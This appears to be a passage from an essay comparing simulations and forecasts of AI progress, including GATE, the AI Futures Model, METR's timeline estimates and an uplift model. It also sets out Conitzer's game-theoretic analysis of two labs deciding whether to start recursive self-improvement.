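Epoch AI and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, have also released interactive models of AI progress. In both, the user changes assumptions about the world instead of running a company.

| | RSI Simulator | GATE | AI Futures Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Teach the economics of AI research | Explore how automation affects the economy | Forecast when AI will reach certain milestones |
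| What the user sets | Spending on researchers, compute and data | Assumptions such as the pace of hardware improvement | Assumptions about compute, automation and research skill |
| Main output | How early the lab reaches AGI | Paths of investment, automation and economic growth | Dates for milestones, from automated coding to superintelligence |

In Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), investment buys computing power, which lets AI take over more tasks. This raises economic output, part of which is reinvested in AI. A simulated planner chooses how much to invest to maximize the lifetime welfare of a typical household. A GATE user therefore sees what an ideal decision-maker would do under the chosen assumptions, while a player of RSI Simulator makes the decisions and can make bad ones. Players may learn about bottlenecks better by seeing the results of a bad decision, but they learn less about how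 the whole economy would respond.

In GATE, economic growth rises to between 2 and 20 times its recent average of about 3% a year during automation. With the default settings, the planner immediately puts 20% of the world's output, nearly $20 trillion a year, into AI development. Epoch AI calls this unrealistic and lists some likely causes, such as the assumption that AI can replace people at every task without extra equipment like robots.

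Epoch AI also tells users that the results aren't its own forecasts, and that the software sometimes fails to find the planner's best decision. It advises users who get an odd result to change the settings slightly and see whether the result changes a lot. This is good advice for any simulation, including RSI Simulator, where a player who wins by a strange route could repeat it with slightly different spending to see if the win depends on a quirk of the game.

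The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) is closer to the subject of Paradigm's game. It simulates how AI first automates coding and then gains "research taste," the ability to choose good research directions and learn from experiments. AI then does all the research, and progress accelerates if its research taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. Some simulations reach superintelligence within months of full automation. In others, the acceleration fades until the lab gets more compute.

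In RSI Simulator, the player has to pay for data separately and can run short of it, a constraint that both forecasting tools handle poorly. GATE assumes that only computing power and better algorithms improve AI, and the AI Futures Model assumed in 2025 that progress in data keeps pace with progress in algorithms. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, moved his median date from late 2030 to mid-2032 partly because of possible data shortages that the model left out.

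The AI Futures Project does make dated forecasts, so events can prove it wrong. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of that much acceleration by November below 4%.

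The forecasters then kept only the simulations that matched METR's estimate. In those, the median date for an AI that could replace all of a lab's human researchers was February 2027. When they also required a milder speedup in May 2026, the date moved later. They now expect such an AI in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. But METR's estimate is uncertain, and the model had just missed badly for reasons the forecasters couldn't determine, so its predictions for the following year may not be reliable.

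Paradigm makes no forecast, so it can't make this kind of mistake. That is safer, but it also means no news from a real lab can show that the game's settings are wrong.

The way to win on Paradigm's leaderboard is to go as fast as possible. The AI Futures forecasts also assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) states this assumption, but its authors don't recommend going that fast. In November, Lifland and his colleagues called for a pause or a substantial slowdown because they think companies aren't on track to make such an AI safe.

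### What small models are good for

The best defense of a simple model is that people can understand it. The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) describes an alternative with eight, few enough for a critic to find the one that matters most and argue about it. The simpler model gives a median date of late 2032 for automating more than 99% of AI research and development.

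Lifland and colleagues have an even smaller model for predicting when a lab would rather lose its human programmers than its coding AI. They define uplift as how many times faster AI makes a lab's programmers, and assume that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the doubling time was five months, and that uplift would have to reach 20 for a lab to prefer keeping the AI. Uplift minus one would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the predicted date is May 2028.

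Anyone can check how much each estimate changes the forecast date. If the doubling time is 3.6 months, as surveys of Anthropic's staff seem to imply, the date moves to late 2027. If the current uplift is only 1.2, the top of the range in an earlier METR study, the date moves to about May 2029. Changing the required uplift from 20 to the full model's 32 delays the date by less than four months. So for this forecast, measuring how fast uplift is growing is much more useful than settling exactly how much a lab needs.

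Paradigm's explorer offers the same benefit for the economic models, because a user can change one elasticity and keep everything else fixed. A player who has just lost a run can't do this as easily, because many things changed during the run.

But users can't discover that an equation is wrong by adjusting the numbers. When the AI Futures Project replaced its earlier model in 2025, its median date for full coding automation moved about three to five years later. The project said that improvements to the model changed its views more than new evidence about AI did. Users of the old model could not have learned from changing its settings that its account of automation needed replacing. The explorer offers some protection because it contains several models with different structures. Comparing their results for the same lab is probably more useful than fine-tuning any one of them.

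### Adding a second lab

Real AI labs have competitors, and a lab that would prefer to slow down may go ahead because it expects others to. Paradigm has another game about this, Pace, but describes it only as "a multiplayer game about AI race dynamics" and gives no rules or scoring on its page of contests.

In *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025) studied another multiplayer game, in which teams play the roles of technology companies and governments. The companies usually raced each other, and several teams often reached transformative AI at about the same time. The researchers believe the game exposed participants to the complexities of AI governance. That seems plausible, but they relied on facilitators' observations, which are weak evidence of how much participants learned.

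Conitzer uses a much simpler game to show what a second decision-maker changes. Two players each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. Starting brings a player a benefit of 1 and causes expected damage of *r* to both players. A player who holds back gets no benefit from the other's AI.

The result depends on *r* and on whether the two projects' risks add up. They do if each project could cause a separate accident, but not if the technology is either safe or catastrophic for everyone, because a second project then adds no danger. The numbers in the table are what each player gets.

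| Damage, *r* | If the risks add up | If the second project adds no risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | Both start and gain 1/2 | Both start and gain 3/4 |
| 3/4 | Both start and lose 1/2 | Both start and gain 1/4 |
| 3/2 | Neither starts | Both start and lose 1/2, or neither starts |

When the risks add up and *r* is 3/4, the players are in a prisoner's dilemma. If the other player holds back, starting yields 1/4 instead of nothing. If the other player starts, starting as well reduces the loss from 3/4 to 1/2. So both start and each loses 1/2, although they would have had zero if both had held back.

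When *r* is 3/2 and the second project adds no risk, the problem is trust. Neither player would start alone, because the damage is greater than the benefit. But if the other player is going to start, the damage will happen regardless, and joining at least brings the benefit. Conitzer compares this to two neighbors in a duplex that may be extremely flammable. If one neighbor insists on lighting candles, the house will burn down if it is flammable, so the other may as well enjoy candles too.

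Conitzer finds it strange that anyone would end up there, since not lighting candles seems the natural default. He suggests that habit could lead people there. Neighbors who had always lit tiny, safe candles might carry on when the shops sold only large ones. AI companies are similarly used to everyone pushing ahead with less ambitious AI.

He thinks the true risks probably lie somewhere between the two columns. If a second project adds half as much risk as the first, the players face a prisoner's dilemma when *r* is between 2/3 and 1, and a problem of trust when it is between 1 and 2. When *r* is above 2, neither player has a reason to start, whatever the other does.

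These situations need different remedies. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by breaking a promise to hold back, so the players need penalties or some other way to enforce it. In the problem of trust, each player wants to keep the promise as long as the other does, so reliable information about what the other is doing may be enough. Conitzer adds that real labs may not face one clear decision to start, but that people could create one by defining a red line.

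A player of RSI Simulator could compete hard for a place on the leaderboard without facing either problem, as long as one player's run can't harm another's. In Conitzer's game, how much the players need to trust each other depends on how bad the danger is. When the second project adds no risk, holding back is the better choice if the other player's chance of holding back is above 1/*r*. That threshold is two thirds when *r* is 3/2 and 10% when *r* is 10.
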